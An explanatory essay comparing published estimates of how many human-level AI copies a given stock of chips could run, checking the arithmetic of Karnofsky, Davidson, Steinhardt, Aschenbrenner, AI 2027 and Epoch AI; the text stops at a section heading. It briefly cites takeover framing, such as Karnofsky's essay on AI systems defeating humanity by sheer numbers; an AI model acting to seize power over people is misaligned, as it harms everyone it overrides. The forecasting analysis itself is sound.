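# Published estimates of how many AI workers could run at once, compared

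## What a count of AI workers measures, and the figures in circulation

To estimate how many AI workers could run at once, researchers and forecasters take a stock of computer chips and calculate how many copies of a roughly human-level AI system those chips could run. They have published such figures since 2022, mostly to judge how suddenly the supply of skilled labour would grow once somebody had built one capable system. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can start another copy wherever there are chips to run it, without schooling or hiring anyone, so hardware determines the size of the workforce. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, estimated that such copies would multiply a single laboratory's staff by 100,000.

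Published figures range from tens of thousands to billions. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has the leading American AI company running 300,000 copies of its best model in September 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million automated researchers by 2027 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Both forecasts concern AI systems that do AI research, but Aschenbrenner's number is more than 300 times as large. The difference comes partly from different beliefs about chips and partly from counting in different units.

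### Tokens, FLOP and the chips after training

Most of these estimates are about language models, which read and write text in tokens, word pieces averaging about three quarters of an English word. To produce each new token, the computer runs the model's network once from input to output, which engineers call a forward pass. The network's parameters are numbers set during training, and each parameter in use requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 500 billion parameters in use therefore needs about a trillion (10^12) operations per token.

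The unit for these operations is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures the rate per second. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing power, whatever chip supplies it.

During training, the chips process trillions of tokens of text and adjust the model's parameters. During inference, they use the finished model to produce answers. Training requires a forward pass for every token, then a backward pass to calculate the adjustments, which takes about twice as much computation. Inference requires only the forward pass, so a cluster that processed a million tokens a second in training has enough computing power to process about three million a second in inference, though chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. The estimates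 compared here assume that one person's thinking is equivalent to between two and thirteen tokens a second. On that assumption, a cluster that spent months training one model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at about the speed of human thought. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a lot to develop but costs each user very little to run.

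### The equation

Connor Stewart Hunter and Will Taylor wrote *Counting AGIs* for a 2024 course on AI governance. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can by itself do virtually anything a human professional can. To count AGIs, they divide the available computing power by the computing power that one AGI needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a simple example in which hardware of 10^24 FLOP/s, at 10^13 FLOP/s per mind, runs 10^11 minds simultaneously. The same hardware might instead run a single very complicated mind, so the count depends as much on the computing power each mind needs as on the total available.

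Splitting both quantities into their inputs gives a longer form:

Human-equivalents = (compute pool × share given to workers × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × human token rate)

Copies = human-equivalents ÷ speed multiple

The compute pool is the hardware an author assumes is available. Its owner will not give all of it to AI workers, because training new models, running experiments and serving customers also need chips. In June 2027, the company in AI 2027 uses 6% of its computing power for 250,000 copies and 25% for experiments. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the model gets. It can be low because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, assumed utilisation of 5% to 30% when it estimated OpenAI's capacity in October 2025.

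The denominator is the FLOP/s needed to run one human-equivalent, which is FLOP per token multiplied by the human token rate. FLOP per token is a property of the model, but the human token rate is a guess at how many tokens per second would match one person's thinking. Aschenbrenner invites the reader to "consider your internal monologue" and calls his value for this rate a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

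A hypothetical company has 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10^19 FLOP/s. It uses half of them for AI workers and gets a fifth of their rated speed, which leaves 10^18 FLOP/s of useful work. Its model needs 10^12 FLOP per token, so the total token throughput of all copies is a million tokens per second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, the company has 100,000 human-equivalents. But if each copy writes 200 tokens per second, 20 times the human rate, only 5,000 copies are running.

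If we assume a human token rate of only one token per second, the company has a million human-equivalents without buying any more chips. It still has 5,000 copies, because the speed multiple also rises, from 20 to 200. Unlike a count of human-equivalents, a count of copies therefore doesn't depend on the guess about human thinking, provided the author fixes each copy's speed in tokens per second.

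The company can also choose how fast its copies run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as a choice between depth, meaning faster sequential computation, and breadth, meaning more computation in parallel. It adds that operators can start, halt and resume instances as needed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a company can trade k³ ordinary copies for one that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, the company gives up 125 copies for one that is 25 times as fast, and its total output falls to a fifth. That loss appears in the equation as lower utilisation.

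### Copies, human-equivalents, copy-years and working days

A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. AI 2027 counts 300,000 copies, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. That works out to 15 million human-equivalents, a figure AI 2027 does not give. Aschenbrenner's 100 million are already human-equivalents, which he pictures "running day and night". A few paragraphs later he expects 100 million researchers each working at 100 times human speed, which is a hundred times as much labour from the same number of workers.

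*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed quantity of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model therefore counts as several instances, and the population figure measures hardware, not the number of separate programs running.

Karnofsky's figure is a total amount of work. He writes that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies "for about a year each". That is several hundred million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year. The same total would cover ten times as many copies for about five weeks, or a tenth as many for ten years. How many can run at once depends on how fast the owner's chips can compute. Steinhardt also forecast a total in 2023. He estimated that the hardware of whichever organisation trains a leading model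 in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work, adjusted to human working speed.

Some counts of AI workers allow for the hours people don't work. Epoch AI divides the tokens OpenAI could produce in a day by the number that matches one person's eight-hour working day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does the same. An AI that runs 24 hours a day at human speed therefore counts as three workers, so a reader has to divide these figures by three before comparing them with Aschenbrenner's.

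With the same chips, the invented company could therefore report 5,000 workers (copies), 100,000 (human-equivalents) or 300,000 (people working eight-hour days). It could also describe ten years of operation as a million years of human-speed work.

### The figures as published

The best-known phrase in this literature, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects millions of instances. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats that definition and then asks readers to suppose a country of, "say, 50 million people", but shows no calculation for the number. Fortune (2026) reported the millions of instances and the 50 million Nobel Prize winners in successive sentences, so a reader could easily take one figure as the source of the other.

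The earliest count for an existing model comes from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He said in a 2023 interview that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it.

| Source and date | Year the figure refers to | Number | Stated speed | Whose hardware | What one worker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, 2022 | About 2036 | Several hundred million copies for about a year each; later "billions or more" | None | Whoever trains the first human-level system | More or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer |
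| Davidson, 2023 | 2023 | About 300,000 copies | 10 words per second | OpenAI | What GPT-4 could do |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 2030 | 1.8 million years of work | About 5x human | The organisation that trains the model | Superhuman at some tasks, such as coding and mathematics |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, June 2024 | 2027 | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents | Human speed, "soon after" 10x or more | Tens of millions of chips; no owner named | The job of an AI researcher |
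| Amodei, October 2024 | About 2027 | Millions of instances | 10x to 100x human | The cluster that trained the model | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024 | Various years to 2040 | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human-equivalents | Human speed | The developer of the first AGI | Virtually anything a human professional can do |
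| AI 2027, April 2025 | March 2027 | 200,000 copies | 30x human | One fictional company | Coding, better than the best human coder |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | September 2027 | 300,000 copies | About 50x human | The same company | AI research, better than any human |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 2025 | 7 million workers (90% interval 400,000 to about 300 million) | None; eight-hour day | OpenAI | Only tasks AI could already do |
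| Amodei, January 2026 | About 2027 | 50 million people, as a supposition | Ten cognitive actions to a human's one | None named | Far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | 2026 | "At least millions"; 2 million to 200 million in the supplement | None; eight-hour day | One frontier developer, with OpenAI as the example | The work of a top human researcher |

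Readers can make most of these columns comparable by multiplying copies by their speed, dividing eight-hour workers by three, or scaling one company's chips up to another's. They can't convert the last column this way, because the estimates account for ability only by assuming that a certain number of tokens from a model does the work of one person, and that work differs greatly from row to row. Davidson's 300,000 copies were copies of GPT-4, which could not have done most jobs in 2023. Epoch AI warns that its 7 million AI workers could not replace 7 million employees, because people can do many tasks that the AI systems of 2025 could not do with any amount of computing power.

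Nobody has a general rate for converting between competent remote workers and scientists of Nobel rank. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. AI 2027 gives a rate only for coding. It treats 200,000 copies of its March model as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or four copies to one such coder. That rate is of little use for comparing them at choosing which experiments to run, where the scenario's human researchers still contribute.

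A more capable system may need more FLOP per token or more tokens per task, and either would reduce the number of workers a given set of chips could run. Chan and colleagues therefore give their figure on the condition that AI with expert-level research ability costs about as much to run as the systems of 2026.

Even when workers are equally able, results depend on more than labour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability, because the outputs of parallel copies need not be independent and a weakness in the shared model may appear in all of them. Research also needs experiments, which use the same scarce chips as the AI workers. In AI 2027, the 200,000 superhuman coders in March make the company's algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

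## Recovering a count from a training budget: Karnofsky, Davidson and Steinhardt

Nobody knows how many chips a company will have when it first builds an AI that can do a person's job. But it must have enough to train the model, and those chips will still be there when training ends. The training-budget method takes them as the compute pool and works out how many copies they could run. Davidson explained it in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, where he started from three guesses: the computation for training, the computation for one forward pass, and the number of months the training run takes. The calculation has three steps:

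1. Divide the training computation, in FLOP, by the length of the training run in seconds. The result is the compute pool in FLOP/s.
2. Multiply the FLOP per token by the human token rate. The result is the running cost.
3. Divide the compute pool by the running cost to get human-equivalents.

Davidson's toy example came to 40 million forward passes per second. At ten tokens per second per person, the rate he used elsewhere, that would be four million human-equivalents.

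Karnofsky and Steinhardt also both used a shortcut. They divided the training computation by the computation needed per second to run one copy at human speed, which gives the total seconds of human-speed work that the training budget could support. The shortcut doesn't require the length of the training run, but its result is in copy-years, so it doesn't give the number of copies that could run at once.

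### Karnofsky's 300 million years

In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system would take about 10^30 FLOP to train and about 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years of work, which he rounds to 300 million.

This calculation doesn't use a human token rate because Karnofsky started from estimates of the human brain. He adapted them from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measures the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second, which is how much the model performs while doing one second's worth of human-speed thinking. She considers six hypotheses for how much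 computation training would take, each tied to a biological quantity such as the size of the genome or the computation a brain performs while a person grows up.

Three of the six start from the brain's processing power and differ in what Cotra calls the effective horizon length. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A second of text may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but each data point could be a year long for a model learning a skill whose results only show after a year. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

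Karnofsky wanted an example in which AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036, so he assumed both that somebody would spend unusually heavily and that building the AI would turn out to be fairly easy. His 10^30 FLOP is about ten times what Cotra expected to be available for a training run in that year. It is also at about the 30th percentile of her short-horizon hypothesis, which has a median of about 10^31 FLOP.

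Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a model, 10^14 FLOP/s, is further from Cotra's than he indicates. He describes it as about a tenth of her central estimate and well within her error bars. It is a tenth of her central estimate for the human brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s, but for a transformative model she used 10^16, because she judged the neural networks of 2020 less efficient than brains. Karnofsky is counting models, so his figure is a hundredth of the relevant estimate. With 10^16 FLOP/s and the same training budget, the total falls from 317 million copy-years to 3.2 million.

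Karnofsky adds that Cotra's central assumptions would have given a higher figure than his, but whether they would depends on which hypothesis one takes as central. The copy-years below come from dividing each of her median training requirements by 10^16 FLOP/s, a calculation that neither author published.

| Hypothesis about training | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Copy-years the budget would pay for |
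|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one human brain | 10^27 | 3,200 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 32 million |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 9.5 billion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 95 billion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 320 trillion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 320 quadrillion |

Karnofsky is right about the four larger budgets and wrong about the short-horizon hypothesis, the one he had drawn on for his training figure.

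The spread is enormous because the number of copies depends on how much experience the model needs in training. Cotra's neural-network formula multiplies the computation needed to run the model for one subjective second by the horizon length and the number of data points. Dividing the training computation by the first of these gives the total subjective time the model spends learning. Karnofsky's 300 million years is therefore also the amount of experience his AI would need before it could do what an adult human does. The more slowly a model learns, the more hardware its developer needs for training, and the more copies that hardware can run afterwards. If an AI learned as efficiently as a child, its developer would have only enough hardware to run very few copies.

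The count therefore depends on the arrival date. Karnofsky says a date later than 2036 would only increase his numbers, and by the same reasoning an earlier one should lower them. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the forecasts against data from 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines more hardware with better algorithms. Extra spending on chips would only make Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP available sooner. Better training algorithms would let a company reach human level with less training compute, and it would then have fewer copies, unless the same improvements also reduced the compute needed to run the model.

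### The missing input: how long training took

Karnofsky doesn't say how long the developer's chips would take to perform 10^30 FLOP. If training took a year, the chips perform 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s and can run 317 million copies at human speed. If it took 100 days, they perform 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s and can run about 1.2 billion.

The difference is all hardware. A developer who finishes the same training run in 100 days must have 3.65 times as many chips as one who takes a year, about 116 million H100-equivalents against 32 million, even with every chip at its full rated speed. Over 100 days the larger fleet would complete the same 317 million copy-years that the smaller one completes in a year. (Karnofsky's "billions or more" is a separate claim, about buying extra hardware after training.)

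Karnofsky himself omits the words "for about a year each" in his appendix, writing that the first company to develop such an AI "quickly starts running large numbers of copies (hundreds of millions or more)". That number follows from his inputs if the training run lasted about a year or less. After a three-year run, the same company could run only about 106 million copies at a time.

### Objections to Karnofsky's number

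One obvious objection is the cost. At 2021 prices of roughly a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost ten trillion dollars, about a tenth of the world's annual output. But if the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it halves six times between 2021 and 2036, and the cost falls to about $160 billion, which a large government could pay. If nobody could pay it, human-level AI would arrive later or by a cheaper route, so the objection is a reason to question the date and the budget, but not the division.

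Another worry is that no organisation could use hundreds of millions of new workers. A manager who received even a thousand overnight would need to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop them from duplicating each other's work. Copies could supervise other copies, and some kinds of research divide easily into separate tasks. But a new medicine would still need trials and a regulator's approval, and a new machine would still need a factory. I think this is a good reason to expect less from each additional copy, but it doesn't change the number of copies the hardware can run.

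Rivalry between governments could reduce the count. If the first human-level AI appears during an arms race, its owner may want the chips for surveillance, military systems or training a more powerful successor. Karnofsky assumes that all the training hardware runs copies, so if the owner uses half of it for other purposes, the number of copies halves.

The owner may also have little time before a competitor catches up, in which case the length of training affects the total amount of work. With a six-month lead, for example, hardware from a year-long training run would supply about 160 million copy-years, and hardware from a 100-day run about 580 million.

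Karnofsky says hundreds of millions of copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy needs as much compute to run as Cotra estimates, the number of copies falls by a factor of 100. They would still outnumber Google's staff at least ten to one, but would be less than a thousandth of the world's working-age population. His claim that AIs could rival humanity in numbers would then depend almost entirely on the growth he expects afterwards.

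### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

In his 2023 post for Cotra and Piper's blog, Davidson applied the method to an existing model, GPT-4. He took an outside estimate that OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it and assumed that training took four months. He rounded the resulting compute pool to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which corresponds to a run of 10^7 seconds, or just under 116 days.

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred the FLOP per token from the Chinchilla scaling law. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer gets the best model for a given training budget by increasing parameters and training data in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of 3 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 500 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens. Such a model needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. OpenAI's training chips could therefore perform three million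 forward passes per second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens per second each.

Davidson notes that the chips wouldn't have enough memory to hold 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's parameters. They don't need to, because one set can serve many tasks at once. He shows only that the chips could do the arithmetic for 300,000 streams of work.

Davidson first uses ten tokens per second just as a convenient speed for generating text. When he turns to a future model, he treats that speed as a human token rate by assuming that each forward pass is worth 0.1 seconds of a researcher's thought. Cotra had expected between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second to match a person, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Davidson's rate is at the top of that range, so his count is low by her standards. At one token per second, the same chips would supply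 three million human-equivalents.

He then imagined two successors, GPT-5 and GPT-6, each with ten times the parameters and training data of the model before. (These are hypothetical, not any models OpenAI later released under those names.) With ten times the parameters, each token takes ten times as much computation, and with ten times as many tokens, training takes a hundred times as much. If the run still takes four months, the developer must have a hundred times the computing power. Each copy uses only ten times as much as before, so the number of copies grows tenfold. Davidson gives "millions" of tasks for GPT-5 and "tens of millions" for GPT-6, and his inputs give 3 million and 30 million. Since he supposed that OpenAI had about 300 researchers working on capabilities, 30 million copies would be the 100,000-fold increase in the post's opening lines.

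Since a token of inference costs about a third as much as a token of training, we can write the calculation more simply:

Human-equivalents = (3 × training tokens) ÷ (training time in seconds × human token rate)

For GPT-4 that is 3 × 10^13 ÷ (10^7 × 10), or 300,000. Model size cancels out because a larger model takes more compute to train and to run in the same proportion. Davidson's count rises with model size only because developers following Chinchilla train larger models on more data. The count for language models therefore depends on the amount of training data, much as the count in Cotra's formula depended on how much experience the model needed.

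The equation also shows how much hardware Davidson has to assume. His GPT-6 would need a compute pool of 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 30 million H100-equivalents at full rated speed. GPT-4 needed 3,000, so the hardware grows 10,000-fold while the number of copies grows 100-fold. If OpenAI had instead trained his GPT-5 on ten times GPT-4's hardware for ten times as long, the count would have stayed at 300,000.

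### Steinhardt's GPT2030

Steinhardt forecast the abilities of a hypothetical language model he called GPT2030. He began with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and each forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so the training compute would be enough for about 9 × 10^11 forward passes.

To convert these into human time, he assumed that humans think at 380 words per minute. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens per minute, or a little over eight per second. GPT-3's training budget would then be enough for about 3,400 years of thinking.

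For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training budget of 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. This was a compromise between an extrapolation of past trends (4.7 × 10^28) and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus (2.3 × 10^27). Under Chinchilla scaling, data grows with the square root of the budget, so the years of thinking grow about 180-fold. He multiplied by a further four because OpenAI had made GPT-3 about four times larger than the scaling law recommends. The result was 2.5 million years of thinking.

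He then lowered the 180-fold increase to about 100-fold, with a possible range of 12 to 200, because developers might run short of text to train on. Multiplying his factors gives about 1.4 million years, a little below the 1.8 million he reports. The gap is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million, which covers only the middle half of his probability distribution and which he suspected was too narrow.

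The human word rate matters more. Steinhardt chose 380 words per minute because estimates for reading, listening and thinking cluster around it. But the thinking estimate counts the flashes of words that pass through a person's mind. When researchers expand those flashes into full sentences, the rate rises to about 4,200 words per minute. If a model needs full sentences to do the same thinking, Steinhardt's total falls by a factor of 11, to about 160,000 years.

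Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to work at five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. He concluded that it could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, a fifth of a year. That would require 1.8 million copies running at once, each at five times human speed. Together they equal nine million human-equivalents, or about 40 million people working 2,000 hours a year.

Elsewhere in the same forecast, Steinhardt assumes that the training run lasts less than 1.2 years and infers that the developer has enough chips to run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. The same chips could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed, which would take 1.2 years to finish the work. To finish in 2.4 months, the developer must either have completed training in 2.4 months or have expanded to six times as many chips since. Steinhardt thought an organisation with strong reasons might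 expand about tenfold, so a sixfold expansion is within what he considered possible.

Steinhardt's most dramatic illustration leaves out the extra hardware it would require. He suggests running the copies at 125 times human speed, with a fivefold loss in output, so that they complete 360,000 years of work in three days. His calculation includes the loss of output, but chips that took 1.2 years to perform the training computation can't perform the same amount in three days. A developer would need about 150 times as many. On the original chips, the accelerated copies would take the full 1.2 years, and only 2,400 of them could run at once.

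Steinhardt's result agrees well with Davidson's. He guessed that GPT-4's training budget would cover 130,000 years of human-speed work, and Davidson's 300,000 copies running for 116 days amount to 95,000 years. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, since both relied on Chinchilla and chose similar human token rates.

Steinhardt's and Davidson's estimates are much lower than Karnofsky's. Steinhardt calculated that a training budget of 10^30 FLOP should be enough for about 18 million years of work, and extending Davidson's GPT-6 to the same budget gives about 17 million, compared with Karnofsky's 317 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the compute needed to run each worker. A Chinchilla-style model trained with that budget would have about 90 trillion parameters and, at Steinhardt's human token rate, would need about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 15 times Karnofsky's figure. That is close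 to Cotra's estimate for the brain and well below her estimate for a transformative model.

### How the method goes wrong

Steinhardt's three days and Karnofsky's appendix show how easily a total amount of work can be mistaken for a number of workers running at once, even by the people who calculated it. Converting copy-years into a number of workers requires the length of the training run. If the author doesn't give one, a reader can try several. For example, 1.8 million copy-years implies 7.2 million human-equivalents if the run lasts three months, and 1.8 million if it lasts a year.

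The method also assumes that chips are as efficient in inference as in training. An estimate of training computation counts the operations the chips actually performed, so dividing it by the length of the run gives a speed that already reflects their utilisation in training. Utilisation is higher in training because the chips can process many tokens together. If they reached 40% of their rated speed while training GPT-4 but only 10% while running it, Davidson's 300,000 copies would fall to 75,000. A loss of this size seems realistic, given that Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% for OpenAI in 2025.

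Running copies faster can reduce their total output. Davidson says that a developer could replace ten million AIs at human speed with 100,000 at 100 times that speed, which would keep total output the same. Under Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, the developer would get only 10,000 copies at the higher speed if human speed were the most efficient setting.

The chips used for one training run may be a small part of what a company owns. The training-budget method leaves out the rest, so it usually underestimates how much the company could run in total. Steinhardt made this point about his own number. He put GPT-4's training at about 0.01% of the world's computing resources, which left plenty of room for OpenAI to acquire more.

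The published FLOP for a final run can also omit computation used to make the model. Steinhardt considered a developer who runs out of human text and has the model write its own training material. In his example, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and about five are good enough to use. Each useful example then takes as much computation as 8.4 forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. A forecaster who counts only the training on the finished examples would miss nearly two thirds of the computation and underestimate the developer's hardware proportionately.

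## Recovering a count from token prices: Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner uses prices to estimate how many tokens a chip can produce, so his method doesn't require a training run or the size of a model. OpenAI hadn't said how many tokens one of its chips could produce, but it published a price per token, and chip rental prices are public. If customers pay roughly what the hardware costs to rent, dividing a chip's hourly rent by the price per token gives the number of tokens it produces in an hour. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he multiplies that number by the number of chips he expects in 2027, measured in A100-equivalents. The A100, which Nvidia sold before the H100, performs about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a little under a third of the H100's rate.

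| Step | Aschenbrenner's figure | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2027 | "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents | 30 million, to match his later lines |
| Rent | About $1 per chip-hour | $30 million an hour |
| Price of GPT-4 Turbo | $0.03 per thousand tokens | 33,333 tokens per dollar |
| Token throughput | About a trillion tokens an hour | A trillion |
| Human token rate | 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 an hour |
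| Human-equivalents on all the chips | About 200 million | 167 million |
| Human-equivalents on half the chips | 100 million | 83 million |

The rounding raises the answer by only a fifth. His vague chip count matters more, since 20 million chips would give 56 million human-equivalents after halving and 90 million would give 250 million. At these prices an hour of human-speed thinking costs 18 cents, so the calculation implies that each A100 can do the thinking of 5.6 people.

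Aschenbrenner doesn't say who owns the chips. He expects the largest training clusters alone to approach 10 million A100-equivalents or more, with much larger fleets for inference. Those numbers are large for one company but not for the whole world. In the chip supply chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimates global production for 2024 at 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 to 30 million A100-equivalents. Yet he compares the resulting workforce with the few hundred researchers at a single leading lab.

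Aschenbrenner halves the count to leave chips for experiments, but he doesn't justify that fraction. The company in AI 2027 gives its copies 6% of its computing power, and at that share Aschenbrenner's chips would run 10 million human-equivalents. He also points out that a trillion tokens an hour is nearly an internet's worth of text every day, but he gets this figure from the same multiplication, so it isn't a separate check.

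### What a token price includes

An A100 that produces a dollar's worth of tokens per hour produces 9.3 tokens a second. Davidson estimated that GPT-4 needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, so an A100 running at full speed would produce about 310 tokens a second. If the price covered only hardware, OpenAI would therefore have been getting 3% of its chips' rated speed. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI in 2025 was 5% to 30%, which would multiply Aschenbrenner's count by 1.7 to 10.

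Profit probably explains part of the gap. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI kept a gross margin of about 30% in late 2025, after paying for the computing power that ran its models. If 70 cents of each dollar goes on hardware, Aschenbrenner's 167 million becomes about 240 million. But that margin includes the cost of serving people who pay nothing. They cite reporting that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion in 2025 on computation for paying users, against revenue of about $13.1 billion, or 34 cents per dollar. On that basis the count is about 485 million and the implied utilisation about 9%, which is within Epoch AI's range. These figures combine subscriptions with token sales to developers and come from two years after OpenAI set GPT-4 Turbo's price, so they show only the rough size of the correction.

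Utilisation also depends on how many requests a chip handles together. In an example from Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, an A100 running a small network for a single request spends 330 microseconds reading parameters from memory and 1.6 microseconds calculating, so it uses about 0.5% of its full speed. With 256 requests in one batch, it reads the parameters only once and can in theory reach full speed. A company running millions of its own copies might fill its batches better than OpenAI could, because OpenAI's customers chose when to send requests. If so, the company would get more tokens from each chip than the price implies.

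The method also gives a lower count when chip rents fall, even though the chips can do the same work. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes how the rent on an H100 fell from $8 an hour to $2. Sellers had pitched the H100 as three times as powerful as an A100, so the rent per A100-equivalent fell from about $2.67 an hour to $0.67. Aschenbrenner uses $1, which lies between the two. If we use $0.67 instead and keep the token price the same, his 30 million chips produce 111 million human-equivalents rather than 167 million. The method works only if the rent is what OpenAI was paying when it chose its token price.

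All of these corrections except the lower rent raise the count, but including input tokens lowers it. The $0.03 is OpenAI's price for tokens the model writes, but an AI researcher would also read papers, code and experimental results, and OpenAI charges for those tokens too. Elsewhere in the essay series, Aschenbrenner compares the cost of running different models on a mathematics test and assumes that output accounts for a third of the cost of an answer. If the same were true of AI research, the count would fall from 167 million to 56 million.

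### Whether a better model would cost the same per token

GPT-4 Turbo couldn't do an AI researcher's job, so the calculation also depends on the far more capable model of 2027 costing about as much per token. Aschenbrenner could have started from a cheaper model. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o at half GPT-4 Turbo's output price, which would have doubled his count. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $1.05 per million output tokens, which would have given 4.8 billion human-equivalents before halving. He gives two reasons for expecting the price to stay about the same.

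Token prices have tended to fall as models have improved. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at release. GPT-4, a much better model, cost $30 for input and $60 for output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price.

Only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows a new level of ability offered at the old price. The Gemini example shows an existing level getting cheaper, which nobody disputes. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the cheapest model that matches GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and found that the price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. But an automated researcher has to do what no earlier model could, so the price of old abilities is of little use in predicting its price.

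Frontier prices haven't stayed flat since. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found in three years of data that the prices of companies' flagship models fell and then rose again, with Google's tripling each year. He suspects that OpenAI subsidised its flagship for a while. If so, part of the rise came from companies ending a discount. A tripled price would cut Aschenbrenner's count to a third even if the companies' chips could still run as many copies as before.

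His other reason is theoretical. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training computation. Aschenbrenner applies this to effective compute. If physical computation grows by a factor C and better algorithms add a factor A, the model's size grows by √(C × A). If the better algorithms also make a model of any given ability A times cheaper to run, we get:

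Growth in cost per token = √(C × A) ÷ A = √(C ÷ A)

The cost per token stays flat when C equals A, and Aschenbrenner argues that hardware and algorithms have contributed about equally to progress. But for 2027, his best guess is that algorithms improve 100-fold on GPT-4, while for training clusters he considers a 100-fold increase very likely and something closer to 1,000-fold plausible. His chip count assumes the larger increase. With C at 1,000 and A at 100, each token costs 3.2 times as much and the 83 million human-equivalents become 26 million.

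Aschenbrenner grants that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to running the model. The formula is very sensitive to this. If a 100-fold saving in training brought only a tenfold saving in running, tokens would cost 32 times as much and the count would be 2.6 million. The formula also leaves out the many savings engineers find that apply only to running models, which would raise the count.

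The argument is also partly circular. One of Aschenbrenner's grounds for giving algorithms half the credit is that GPT-4 cost about the same as GPT-3. He reasons that a larger model should have been more expensive, so better algorithms must have made up the difference, though he calls this calculation "very naive". He then uses the half share to argue that prices will stay flat. He also has independent evidence, including an estimate by Epoch AI that algorithms for language models improved about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, close to the growth rate of training computation. So it's reasonable to expect large savings from algorithms, but much less certain that they will cancel the cost of larger models to within a factor of three.

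A better model may also write more tokens for each task. Aschenbrenner says he allowed for this by setting the human token rate at 100 a minute. The count depends heavily on that rate, which he took from introspection. Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute would reduce the 83 million to 17 million, and his rate of about 5,600, for thoughts expanded into full sentences, would reduce it to 1.5 million.

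### Trading copies for speed

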